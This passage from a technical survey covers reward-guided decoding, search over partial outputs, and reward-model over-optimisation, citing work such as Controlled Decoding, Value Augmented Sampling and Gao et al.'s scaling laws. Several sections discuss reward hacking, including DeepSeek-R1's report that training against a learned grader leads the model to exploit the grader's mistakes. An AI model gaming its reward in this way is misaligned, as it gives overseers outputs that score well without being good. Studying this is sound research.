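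In the three-response example, CD-FUDGE trains on cases where opening B is followed by a 0 or a 1, and it has to average many of them to reach 0.5. CD-Q computes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 directly, once V is right about the two endings. Because CD-Q averages using the base model's probabilities, it can also learn from responses from other sources, but it needs access to those probabilities during training. It also uses V's estimates for tokens that never followed the prefix in the data, and those estimates may be badly wrong.

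Han and colleagues used temporal-difference learning, which blends the two kinds of target. The standard name is TD(λ), but its λ has nothing to do with guidance strength, so the formula here uses α:

target(prefix) = (1 − α) × V(next prefix) + α × target(next prefix)

The next prefix is the one that followed in the sampled response, and the recursion ends with the final reward. Suppose a response has two tokens left, V is 0.6 at the next prefix, and the final reward is 0. With α = 1 the target is 0, the same as in CD-FUDGE. With α = 0 it is 0.6, and with α = 0.5 it is 0.3. A high α makes the targets noisy, while a low α spreads V's errors to earlier prefixes.

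| Method | Target for each prefix | Training text | Needed from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-Augmented Decoding | Human label of the whole text | Labelled human writing | Nothing |
| PARGS | Which response people preferred | Preference pairs | Nothing |
| CD-FUDGE | Reward of the finished response | Base model's responses | Samples |
| CD-Q | Average value one token later | Any scored responses | Next-token probabilities |
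| Value Augmented Sampling | Blend of later values and final reward | Base model's responses | Samples |

Even the methods that need samples can collect them once and reuse them, because the base model is frozen. PPO has to generate new responses throughout training, since each update changes the model that produces them. Han and colleagues attribute much of PPO's instability to these changes. The reused samples come from one base model, though, which matters when a developer wants to use the scorer with another.

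### Controlled Decoding on length and helpfulness

Mudgal and colleagues first tried to make replies longer, using log(length / 1,024) as the reward. Length is a good test of the method because a program can measure it exactly, so there is no flawed reward model to exploit. The language model and the value function were both versions of PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model.

Blockwise guidance with CD-Q and six candidates per block gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. For both methods, the paper plots upper bounds on KL instead of measured divergences. The agreement is plausible, since the bound for best-of-50 is 2.9 and six candidates per block reach the same bound after three blocks. CD-FUDGE did much worse blockwise. Its length predictions were far noisier than those of CD-Q when compared with actual lengths, and the researchers suspect this was the cause.

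The results were weaker for helpfulness and harmlessness, where a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the reward and a larger PaLM 2 model judged the replies. Tokenwise guidance was little better than the baselines. Blockwise guidance improved the replies substantially with either value function but did not match best-of-n. On summaries, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO, a relative of DPO, but again fell short of best-of-n.

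One check helps to explain the shortfall. Mudgal and colleagues used each scorer to pick the preferred response in pairs of finished responses:

| Scorer | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| CD-FUDGE | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| CD-Q | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Guessing would score 0.50, so the value functions kept only about 60% of the reward model's advantage over chance on the test pairs. These pairs were finished responses, for which the correct value is the reward, so the value functions lost accuracy because they failed to match the reward model, not because they had to predict how a response would continue. Mudgal and colleagues attribute this to noisy training data. Best-of-n avoids the problem by using the reward model itself.

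They also compared the methods with equal compute on helpfulness and harmlessness, starting from a model already trained with DPO. With four candidates each, blockwise guidance and best-of-n performed about equally, so the large compute saving on length did not carry over to this goal, which developers care about more.

### Value Augmented Sampling against PPO and best-of-128

Han and colleagues report better results for tokenwise guidance. They trained value functions for three qualities of a summary: whether the source supports it, whether it captures the main ideas and whether it is concise. The base model was a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B. GPT-4 then compared their summaries with those of other methods, and the table shows how often it preferred Value Augmented Sampling:

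| Opponent | Average | Conciseness | Main ideas | Supported by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75.0% | 74.9% | 77.0% | 73.1% |
| PPO | 60.1% | 56.2% | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| PPO with tree search | 57.0% | 54.0% | 54.7% | 62.2% |
| FUDGE | 59.7% | 58.8% | 61.1% | 59.2% |
| Best-of-128 | 49.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 49.7% |

The near tie with best-of-128 is the most impressive of these results, because Value Augmented Sampling used at most a sixth of the computation. With 20 candidates per token and a value network as large as the language model, it needs about 21 model passes per token, compared with 128 for best-of-128. With the same amount of computation, best-of-n could draw only about 21 samples, and should perform worse than best-of-128.

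On conciseness, PPO got a higher reward but lost the GPT-4 comparison, so some of its extra reward did not reflect better summaries. The FUDGE baseline is not fully comparable with the other methods because it learned from the human labels, while they optimised a reward model.

On dialogue, Value Augmented Sampling beat DPO in 55% of comparisons and again matched best-of-128. PPO did badly, but Han and colleagues could not get it to train stably after trying three codebases and more than 20 settings, so the result is weak evidence of how a well-tuned PPO would perform.

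Why did tokenwise guidance keep up with best-of-128 here, when it lost to best-of-10 in Rashid and colleagues' dialogue test and lagged behind best-of-n in Controlled Decoding? The decoding rules are almost identical, which points to the value functions. Han and colleagues measured how much accuracy matters by training on datasets of different sizes and checking each value function against the average reward of ten sampled completions:

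| Training examples | Squared error of the value function | Reward of the guided model |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.852 | 0.287 |
| 64,000 | 0.811 | 0.355 |
| 96,000 | 0.676 | 0.411 |

The scorer's size probably matters too. On dialogue, a value function with one billion parameters beat the base model in 68% of comparisons but did worse than a larger one. In the PARGS dialogue test, the scorer was about a twentieth the size of the language model. No experiment has varied the training target, the data and the scorer's size separately across these methods, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

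Han and colleagues also guided GPT-3.5 on a task that required calls to a home-search tool. They used a one-billion-parameter value function trained on GPT-3.5's successes and failures on 8,000 queries. At run time it could rescore only the five most probable tokens, because OpenAI's interface returned no more. With one worked example in the prompt, guidance raised the success rate from 62.8% to 84.5%. Without the example, when the base model was much less capable of the task, guidance raised the rate only from 17.4% to 27.9%.

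### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The main results for ARGS, Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling date from 2023 and 2024, and most involve language models of about seven billion parameters or fewer. Most of these methods run the scorer on every candidate token, and later work has concentrated on the computation this takes. *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (Rashid, 2026) describes FaRMA, a scorer first published in 2025 that reads the prefix once and outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. With FaRMA, generating a Reddit summary took 2.99 seconds on average, compared with 19.4 seconds for earlier reward-guided methods.

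Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, get the same saving by using a small language model π_r as the scorer. The reward for a response is the log-probability that π_r assigns to it, and training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses. The decoder then samples from

π(token | prefix) ∝ π_ref(token | prefix) × π_r(token | prefix)^λ

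This scorer is trained only on full responses, but it avoids the problem in Theorem 1. The probability of a prefix must equal the total probability of its completions, so the scores of all full responses determine the scores of their prefixes.

The rule still differs from the exact one. Suppose π_r has learned the three-response example perfectly, so that it weights each full response by exp(4 × reward). With the decoder's exponent λ set to 1, the decoder picks opening B 88% of the time, compared with 79% under the exact rule. This is too high because π_r adds up the weights of B's endings without accounting for how often the base model would write them.

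The researchers used a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer to guide LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They report gains of 8.6% on a test of general visual ability and 6.7% on one that checks whether the model reports objects that aren't in the picture. Training the scorer took 0.4 hours, compared with 6.8 to 16.4 hours for the fine-tuning methods they tested. Their main baselines are three such methods and one in which a second model criticises the reasoning, so the results don't show whether token-level guidance beats best-of-n.

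*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) compares its method with best-of-n and with rejection sampling, which draws responses until one scores high enough. Its token-level baseline is ARGS, with 25 candidates per token. ARGS scores prefixes with a reward model that was never trained on them, so it is much easier to beat than a well-trained value function.

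## Search over partial outputs and how value errors compound

Value functions only roughly estimate how a response will turn out. The damage from their errors depends partly on the decoder, because some decoders commit to each token as soon as they choose it, while others compare long stretches of text or even delete text they have already generated.

The table orders five search procedures by how much text each evaluates before selecting any of it, and adds best-of-n for comparison. The compute figures assume a 320-token response divided into ten blocks of 32, with illustrative settings.

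| Procedure | Settings | Commits after | Tokens generated | Scorer calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token reweighting | 10 candidate tokens | One token | 320 | 3,200 |
| Blockwise selection | 6 candidate blocks | One block | 1,920 | 60 |
| Beam search | 4 prefixes, 4 new blocks for each | Several blocks | 4,736 | 148 |
| Tree search | 40 expansions of 4 blocks | The whole search | 5,120 | 160 |
| Backtracking walk | Accurate value function | The whole search | At least 1,760 on average | At least 55 on average |
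| Best-of-6 | 6 responses | The whole response | 1,920 | 6 |

Counting calls underestimates the computation needed to score blocks, because each call has to process 32 new tokens instead of one. But block methods can generate their candidates in parallel, so the waiting time grows more slowly than the computation.

### Errors that grow with length

Rohatgi and colleagues show how errors build up in token reweighting, using the random strings described earlier, in which *c* is forbidden. The target distribution picks *a* and *b* with equal probability. If the value function is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%, the decoder still never picks *c*, but it weights *a* by 1.1 and *b* by 1, so it picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524.

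Nobody would notice this in a single token. Over a long string it becomes obvious, as the total variation distance shows. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A normal approximation gives these values:

| Length | Expected number of a's | Target | Total variation distance |
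|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.4 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 524 | 500 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,238 | 5,000 | 0.98 |

Errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If the value function overrated a at odd positions and b at even ones, the count of a's would be right, but the distance from the target would be the same as if it overrated a at every position, because swapping the names of the letters at even positions turns one case into the other.

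All of these strings are acceptable, so the error skews the sample without lowering the reward. In another example by Rohatgi and colleagues, an error does lower the reward. The tokens are 0 and 1, the base model picks them at random, and the reward is the share of 1s. With the guidance strength they choose, the tilted distribution picks 1 about 73% of the time. But the value function lags by one token, so it gives each prefix the correct value of the prefix one token shorter. Both candidates for the next token then get the same rating, and the decoder picks 1 only 50% of the time, the same as the base model. A real scorer might lag in this way if it lowered its score for an arithmetic slip only when the next line used the wrong number.

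Errors don't grow with length if the value function is consistent, meaning that its rating of a prefix equals the average of its ratings one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Such a function is exactly right for some slightly different reward, so the decoder samples correctly from a slightly different target. The value function in the letters example is inconsistent because it adds 10% to a prefix ending in "a" and removes the bonus if the next letter is "b".

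Training a network by regression on sampled outcomes doesn't guarantee that it will be consistent, whereas the ratio of a response's probability under a fine-tuned model to its probability under the base model is automatically consistent. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this difference explains reports that such implicit value functions guide token choice better than explicit ones.

### Steering fewer tokens

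One way to limit the damage is to consult the value function less often. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, apply guidance only where the base model is uncertain about the next token. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

entropy = −(sum over tokens of probability × log(probability))

Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one token, and it rises as the model spreads its probability over more tokens. If the possible next tokens after "The soup was" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. The best threshold in the experiments was usually around 1.0, so a decoder with that threshold would leave this choice to the base model.

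The researchers tested the method on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty with models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Performance usually peaked when the decoder steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. In most settings, steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. When the decoder steered every token, raising λ sometimes made helpfulness much worse, but sparse guidance could still work at a higher λ.

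Steering a random subset of tokens did worse than steering carefully chosen ones. Steering only the opening tokens worked fairly well for harmlessness when the decoder steered few tokens, but the benefits soon levelled off, and this approach fell behind on helpfulness.

These results depend heavily on learned judges. The reward model that graded the responses came from the same Skywork series as the one that supplied the training rewards, so the two may make the same mistakes. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade responses in some of the settings and found the same relative trends.

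They acknowledge that entropy is an imperfect guide, because some tokens matter a lot even when the base model is sure of them. A model that confidently began a harmful answer would not be steered at that point.

### Choosing whole blocks

Blockwise selection gives the scorer more text to evaluate at each step and reduces the number of decisions that can go wrong. When Mudgal and colleagues varied block size in tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. They did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens because the savings over best-of-n would disappear.

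Part of this result may come from how they measured drift. They plotted the upper bound on KL divergence that grows in proportion to the number of blocks, so halving the block size doubles it, whether or not the text drifts further. The bound is also looser for short blocks. For instance, if all K draws produce the same token, choosing among them changes nothing but still raises the bound. The experiment supports longer blocks, but it probably exaggerates their advantage.

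The number of blocks also determines how much selection can raise the probability of a rare response. The best-of-n limit applies to each block, so each block can multiply the probability by up to K. With K = 6 and ten blocks, a response can become up to 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, times as likely as under the base model. Best-of-6 on whole responses generates the same amount of text but can make a response at most six times as likely.

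Suppose the base model writes a certain response once in a million attempts, and each of the response's ten blocks has a probability of about 0.25 given the blocks before it. If blockwise selection draws six candidates for each block, they include the right one 82% of the time. If the scorer always ranks that block highest, the method returns the whole response about 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14). Best-of-6 returns it at most six times in a million. The higher probability is useful if the response is a rare correct proof, but dangerous if it is harmful text that the scorer scores too highly.

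Blockwise selection also lets a chatbot show each block as soon as the decoder chooses it, whereas best-of-n has to finish every candidate before the chatbot can show any text.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) keeps the total number of candidate blocks fixed but draws more of them early in the response. With 12 candidates for four blocks, a uniform schedule draws 3 for each, while a decaying one might draw 6, 3, 2 and 1. The idea is that the opening largely determines, for example, whether a reply to a dangerous request will refuse or comply.

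They compared the decaying schedule with best-of-30 on eight language models and four tasks, using GPT-4.1 to judge each method's responses against the unguided model's. The decaying schedule had the higher win rate in 31 of the 32 comparisons. On the GSM8K word problems, it gave Mistral-7B a win rate of 77.2%, compared with 53.7% for best-of-30. The exception was Pythia-6.9B on the same problems, where the decaying schedule's win rate was 19.1% and best-of-30's was 21.7%. Some of the other gaps were under two points, which could easily be due to chance with 300 prompts.

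These comparisons change two things at once, since they replace whole responses with blocks and also shift effort earlier. The effect of the schedule alone seems to be smaller. When Quamar and colleagues applied the schedules to beam search, decay beat the uniform schedule on all four models by 1.7 to 5.4 points, though any one of these gaps could be chance.

The justification for the decaying schedule is that reward scores vary most among candidates for the first block. The variance fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth. Part of this drop is expected, because a later block makes up a smaller share of the text being scored.

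They also found that a partial response's score predicts the final score less well near the beginning of the response. The decaying schedule therefore concentrates the search where the candidates differ most but the scorer is least reliable. The gains suggest that variety among candidates mattered more than the scorer's accuracy on these tasks. The weak helpfulness results for opening-token steering suggest that this won't hold everywhere.

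### Keeping several prefixes

Blockwise selection discards all but one candidate after every block. Reward-guided beam search keeps several, which brings it closer still to the Trajectory Transformer's planner. In this version, B is the beam width, K is the number of new blocks per prefix and V is the value function:

```
beams = [prompt]
while any beam is unfinished:
    candidates = finished beams
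    for each unfinished beam:
        repeat K times:
            sample a block from the base model
            add (beam + block) to candidates
    beams = the B candidates with the highest V
return the beam with the highest reward
```

With B = 1, this is blockwise selection. It returns the whole sequence, whereas the robot planner carries out one step and then searches again.

A wider beam protects against a scorer that slightly underrates a good prefix, since the prefix only has to rank among the top B. But the number of sampled blocks rises quickly with the width. In the version by Quamar and colleagues, the width at each stage is also the number of new blocks sampled per prefix. A constant width of 3 over four blocks requires 3 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 30 sampled blocks, and a width of 6 requires 114.

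A beam can also fail when the value function is perfect. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with tokens 0 and 1 and a base model that picks between them at random. For a response of 20 tokens, the rules are:

- If the first token is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten tokens are all 0, and otherwise 0.
- If the first token is 1, the reward is always 1/512.

A response starting with 0 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten 0s, so the average reward after 0 is 1/1,024, half the average after 1. Every prefix that starts with 1 therefore ranks above every prefix that starts with 0 for the first ten tokens. A beam of width 512 or less fills up with prefixes starting with 1 and ends with a reward of 1/512.

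Sampling in proportion to the same exact values works far better. It starts with 0 a third of the time, and from there the values lead it to the ten 0s and a reward of 1, so its average reward is at least 1/3. Drawing ten such samples and keeping the best would give a reward of 1 about 98% of the time.

The beam fails because it ranks prefixes by average reward, which, as in the three-response example, ignores how later decoding steps will steer the response. If the value function instead gave the highest reward reachable from each prefix, even a beam of width 1 would find the best response. The highest reachable reward is much harder to learn, because samples from the base model can be used to estimate the average but rarely include the best continuation.

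Rohatgi and colleagues construct a similar failure for values computed from the exponentiated reward, where beam search gets 1/2 and sampling gets about 2/3. They note that beam search does better in other cases, but cite several experiments in which greedy search with imperfect scores did badly and in which adding randomness or accounting for uncertainty helped.

### Searching a tree

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo, keeps a record of the branches it has tried, so it can go back to prefixes that beam search would have dropped for good. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, use it to steer a large language model with two small ones, a fine-tuned model and its untuned version. The score of a prefix is

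log(probability under the tuned small model / probability under the untuned small model)

so the search favours text that fine-tuning made more likely. Each round has four steps:

1. The program follows the most promising branches down the tree. Its selection rule adds a bonus for branches that it has visited less often, that the large model finds probable, or where the large model is uncertain.
2. The large model writes several new chunks of text at the end of the chosen branch.
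3. The small models score each new prefix.
4. The program passes the best score back up the tree, so that each prefix takes the highest score among its continuations.

After a fixed number of rounds, the program selects complete responses from the most promising branches and returns the one with the best final score.

AlphaGo passes average values back up the tree, which makes sense when an opponent chooses every other move. A single reply has no opponent, so the maximum is the right choice if the scores are accurate. But taking the maximum also favors overestimates. If 16 continuations are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.18 too high on average. With four continuations, it will be about 0.10 too high. A larger search therefore finds better text but also overestimates its value by more.

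Ding and colleagues report that their method beat strong baselines on sentiment control, summarization and instruction following. On summarization, it raised Llama 3 8B's average reward from 1.89 to 2.19.

The best-known negative result comes from the reasoning-model report *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which lists two unsuccessful attempts. One used process reward models, which grade the individual steps of a solution. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. It also found that training against a learned grader leads to reward hacking, in which the model exploits the grader's mistakes.

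The other attempt used Monte Carlo tree search to find answers and then trained the model on them. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, and capping the expansion of each branch left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. It was also difficult to train a sufficiently accurate value model.

Both attempts aimed to improve a model through training, so their results don't rule out guided search in general. DeepSeek acknowledges in its report that process rewards can help rank answers or guide a search, and that tree search with a trained value model can improve answers at inference. Value estimates at run time also helped the 2026 research agents *KARL* and *Seer* on at least some tasks. These agents chose between whole steps, such as search queries, so the value model had far fewer and larger decisions to judge than it would in a token-level search.

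### Deleting text

Rohatgi and colleagues go further with VGB, a decoder that can erase its last token, or its last block if it works in blocks. At each step it chooses at random between adding a token and deleting the last one, with these weights:

weight of adding a token = π_ref(token | prefix) × W(prefix + token)

weight of deleting the last token = W(prefix)

W estimates the exact prefix value. The weights for adding a token are the same as in ordinary token reweighting, so the only essential change is the option to delete a token. The method generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling solutions to combinatorial problems.

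In the letters example, the walk still enters prefixes ending in *a* too often, but in the middle of a string it also deletes a final *a* more often (51.2% of the time) than a final *b* (48.8%). Over many steps, these two effects balance. The walk can enter or leave a finished response only by adding or deleting its last token, and the weight of that link depends on the response's reward, not on an estimate. If the program uses the exact reward for that weight, the walk eventually visits finished responses in exactly the proportions of the tilted distribution. Errors in the estimates affect only how long the walk takes to reach those proportions.

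Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for value estimates that are always within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. Ignoring smaller factors, the number of steps needed is

H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ)

where H is the number of tokens or blocks and δ is the permitted total variation distance from the target. An error of 10% raises this by 46% at any length, whereas in ordinary reweighting it eventually ruins the distribution. The walk may stop at an unfinished response, in which case the program has to run it again, and this brings the total to about H³ steps. A modification reduces it to about H².

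The H² arises because adding and deleting have equal total weight when the values are accurate, so the walk is as likely to move backwards as forwards. It needs about a million moves on average to reach the end of a 1,000-token response. Working in blocks greatly reduces the number of moves. Ten blocks take 100 on average, and the 55 that go forwards account for the minimum of 1,760 generated tokens in the cost table.

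The guarantee requires more of the value function than ordinary training provides. Regression on the base model's responses minimizes average error on those responses, but guidance leads the decoder to text that the base model rarely writes, where the estimates may be useless. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which such a small average error isn't enough for any decoder to find the right responses. They also give a weaker guarantee for estimates that are accurate on average over the target distribution, but it requires on the order of H⁵ steps and ensures only that most of the target's responses keep a reasonable share of their probability.

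Their experiments are small. With value functions trained on the letters task, VGB came closer to the target distribution than token reweighting, and its advantage grew with length. On strings of 32 brackets, they compared VGB with blockwise methods that made as many calls to the base model. Some settings of those methods beat VGB on either accuracy or variety, but none beat it on both.

When a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than token reweighting did. Its error was 69.8 against 92.2, a difference of about two standard errors. VGB was no better at matching the distribution of object types in the tests.

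The simplest experiment needed no trained value function. The same model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e", and the scorer only checked whether an "e" had appeared, with a discount for the tokens still to come. Token reweighting can avoid "e" and still reach a point where every sensible next word contains one. VGB can backtrack from that point, and GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent across a wide range of discounts.

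In these experiments the program stopped at the first finished response, a shortcut the guarantee doesn't cover. Rohatgi and colleagues also acknowledge that the benefits mostly required extra computation.

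## When the reward itself is wrong

Backtracking, wider beams and better value functions all help a decoder find responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model is wrong, those responses can still be poor.

A developer can tell whether the search or the reward model failed by running the reward model on the finished response. A low score means the search failed, as happened when Khanov and colleagues set λ too high in ARGS. A high score on a response that people dislike means the reward model is wrong. The distinction matters because a more thorough search makes up for poor value estimates but also finds more responses that the reward model overrates. Pushing the proxy reward past the point where true quality starts to fall is called over-optimisation.

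### Why the winning score is usually too high

Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the base model's responses. The highest-scoring of 100 responses then scores 3.55 on average, but its true quality averages only 1.77. The other half of the score is error, because the top response is usually both good and overrated. Khalaf and colleagues call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item.

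Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for independent, normally distributed quality and error, which for averages of 0 is

expected true quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Under this formula, selecting from more responses always raises true quality, though by less than it raises the score. True quality can fall only if there is a different kind of error, such as a rare flaw. Suppose the scores are exact for 99% of responses, but the other 1% use a trick that always earns a score of 5, even though their true quality is −2.

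| Responses drawn | Score, random error | True quality, random error | Score, rare flaw | True quality, rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.87 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.09 | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.00 | −2.00 |

The winning score rises in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the decline. Checking a few random responses would probably miss the flaw too.

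Gao and colleagues attribute real declines mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure over-optimisation systematically. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's output against a proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

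The gold score first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the curves well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

PPO: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

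Under that formula, only a large overshoot erases the whole gain over the base model. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, a gold score that peaked at n = 20 would not fall back to the base model's level until n was nearly 10,000.

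Larger proxies and more training data both raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

One prompt in the paper asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 with a small proxy chose "A sponge". Best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, the answer was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge, at 0.55. Most people would presumably prefer the sponge, so the gold model is itself a flawed proxy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

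In Gao and colleagues' experiments, how best-of-n compares with PPO depends on how optimisation is measured. PPO used far more KL divergence to reach the same gold score, but they warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because a model can drift in directions unrelated to the reward. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO started with a larger gap between the two scores than best-of-n, then reached a higher peak gold score.

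Most of the PPO experiments in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used no KL penalty. Adding one had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, and it did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. The paper cautions that this result may depend on the training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

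√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further drift brings no benefit, so a developer who collects more data can allow only slightly more drift.

They tested how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and values of M from 600 to 300,000. A straight line in √log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak score. A line in log M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better in two of the tests with noisy labels, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

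### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the value of a decoding method's parameter past which true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. For best-of-n, the parameter is n.

In their toy example, a response's true reward is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u), where u is its rank in the proxy's ordering, from 0 to 1. The best responses are therefore at about the 92nd percentile of the proxy's ranking, and the proxy overrates the ones above them. On a scale where the best possible response scores 1, a random response averages 0.19. Best-of-12 and best-of-13 tie for the highest average at 0.68, while best-of-100 averages only 0.27.

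Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem says that, as the setting increases, expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. They apply it to best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. This gives four regimes, which depend on how true reward changes at the two ends of the proxy's ranking:

| Regime | True reward near the bottom | True reward near the top | Effect of stronger selection |
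|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with rank | Rises with rank | Helps throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises with rank | Falls with rank | Helps, then harms |
| Reward grokking | Falls with rank | Rises with rank | Harms, then helps |
| Immediate decline | Falls with rank | Falls with rank | Harms throughout |

The theorem is too broad as stated, because it assumes little more than that true reward is bounded. Suppose true reward is 1 for responses in the bottom half of the proxy's ranking and for those between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 0 for all others. The average true reward under best-of-n is then 0.59 with one draw, 0.37 with 3, 0.71 with 25 and 0.37 with 100, so it has two turning points. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with the setting. The conclusion holds if true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking,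 as it does in the toy example. A developer who is unsure whether it does should test a wide range of settings, since stopping at n = 3 here would miss the peak at 25.

HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues built on the theorem, looks for the setting at which a small increase no longer changes expected true reward. For best-of-n, it finds the value of n for which this expression, averaged evenly over all ranks u, equals zero:

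true reward at rank u × (1 + n × log u) × u^(n − 1)

The calculation needs a sample of responses with both proxy scores and true scores. Khalaf and colleagues describe this as a one-time calibration and suggest getting the true scores from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model that needs too much compute for everyday use. Either would be another proxy, so the calibration can only be as good as the scores it provides.

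They first tested hedging, their term for limiting how far a method trusts the proxy, on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They altered the proxy so that it ranked the best summaries in reverse order, and scored each method by the chance that its chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10%. Even when only the top 5% of summaries were reversed, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ did 10% better than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

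A more realistic test used proxy reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model. The proxies were then applied to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Over-optimisation was more pronounced when the training labels contained 25% noise and when the proxy had less data. Where it occurred, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed almost level. Some proxies matched the gold model so poorly that any selection made the responses worse, and it was best to sample from the base model without selection. A few runs showed reward grokking, in which true reward recovered only at large n.

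Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't extend to soft best-of-n, which did well in these tests. HedgeTune also tunes for the average over prompts, but the sponge riddle suggests that the right n can differ greatly from one prompt to the next.

### Coverage and pessimism

How well could any decoder do with an imperfect reward model? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that the answer depends on the reward model's error and on how often the base model produces good responses. They measure the second quantity by comparing the base model with some better policy π_good:

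coverage = average of π_good(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses y from π_good

A policy that always gives one excellent response has a coverage of 100 if the base model writes that response 1% of the time. Despite the name, high coverage is bad, because it means the base model rarely produces what the better policy would.

Huang and colleagues prove that for every decoding method there are cases where it falls short of the better policy by at least

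¼ × √(coverage × mean squared error of the reward model)

With a coverage of 100 and a mean squared error of 0.01, the shortfall is 0.25. The error weights each response by how often the base model writes it, so a reward model could be wrong by a full point on 1% of responses, perfect on the rest, and still have an error of 0.01. If the excellent response is in that 1%, more computation won't reveal the mistake.

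Best-of-n with a well-chosen n can achieve the best possible guarantee, but only under the stricter condition that none of the better policy's responses is too rare under the base model. If n is too large, best-of-n provably over-optimises.

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives less weight to high scores on responses that the base model rarely produces. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on χ² divergence, which equals coverage minus one and is much larger for rare responses. Making a one-in-a-million response certain gives a KL divergence of 13.8 and a χ² divergence of 999,999, so the response would need an enormous score to outweigh the χ² penalty.

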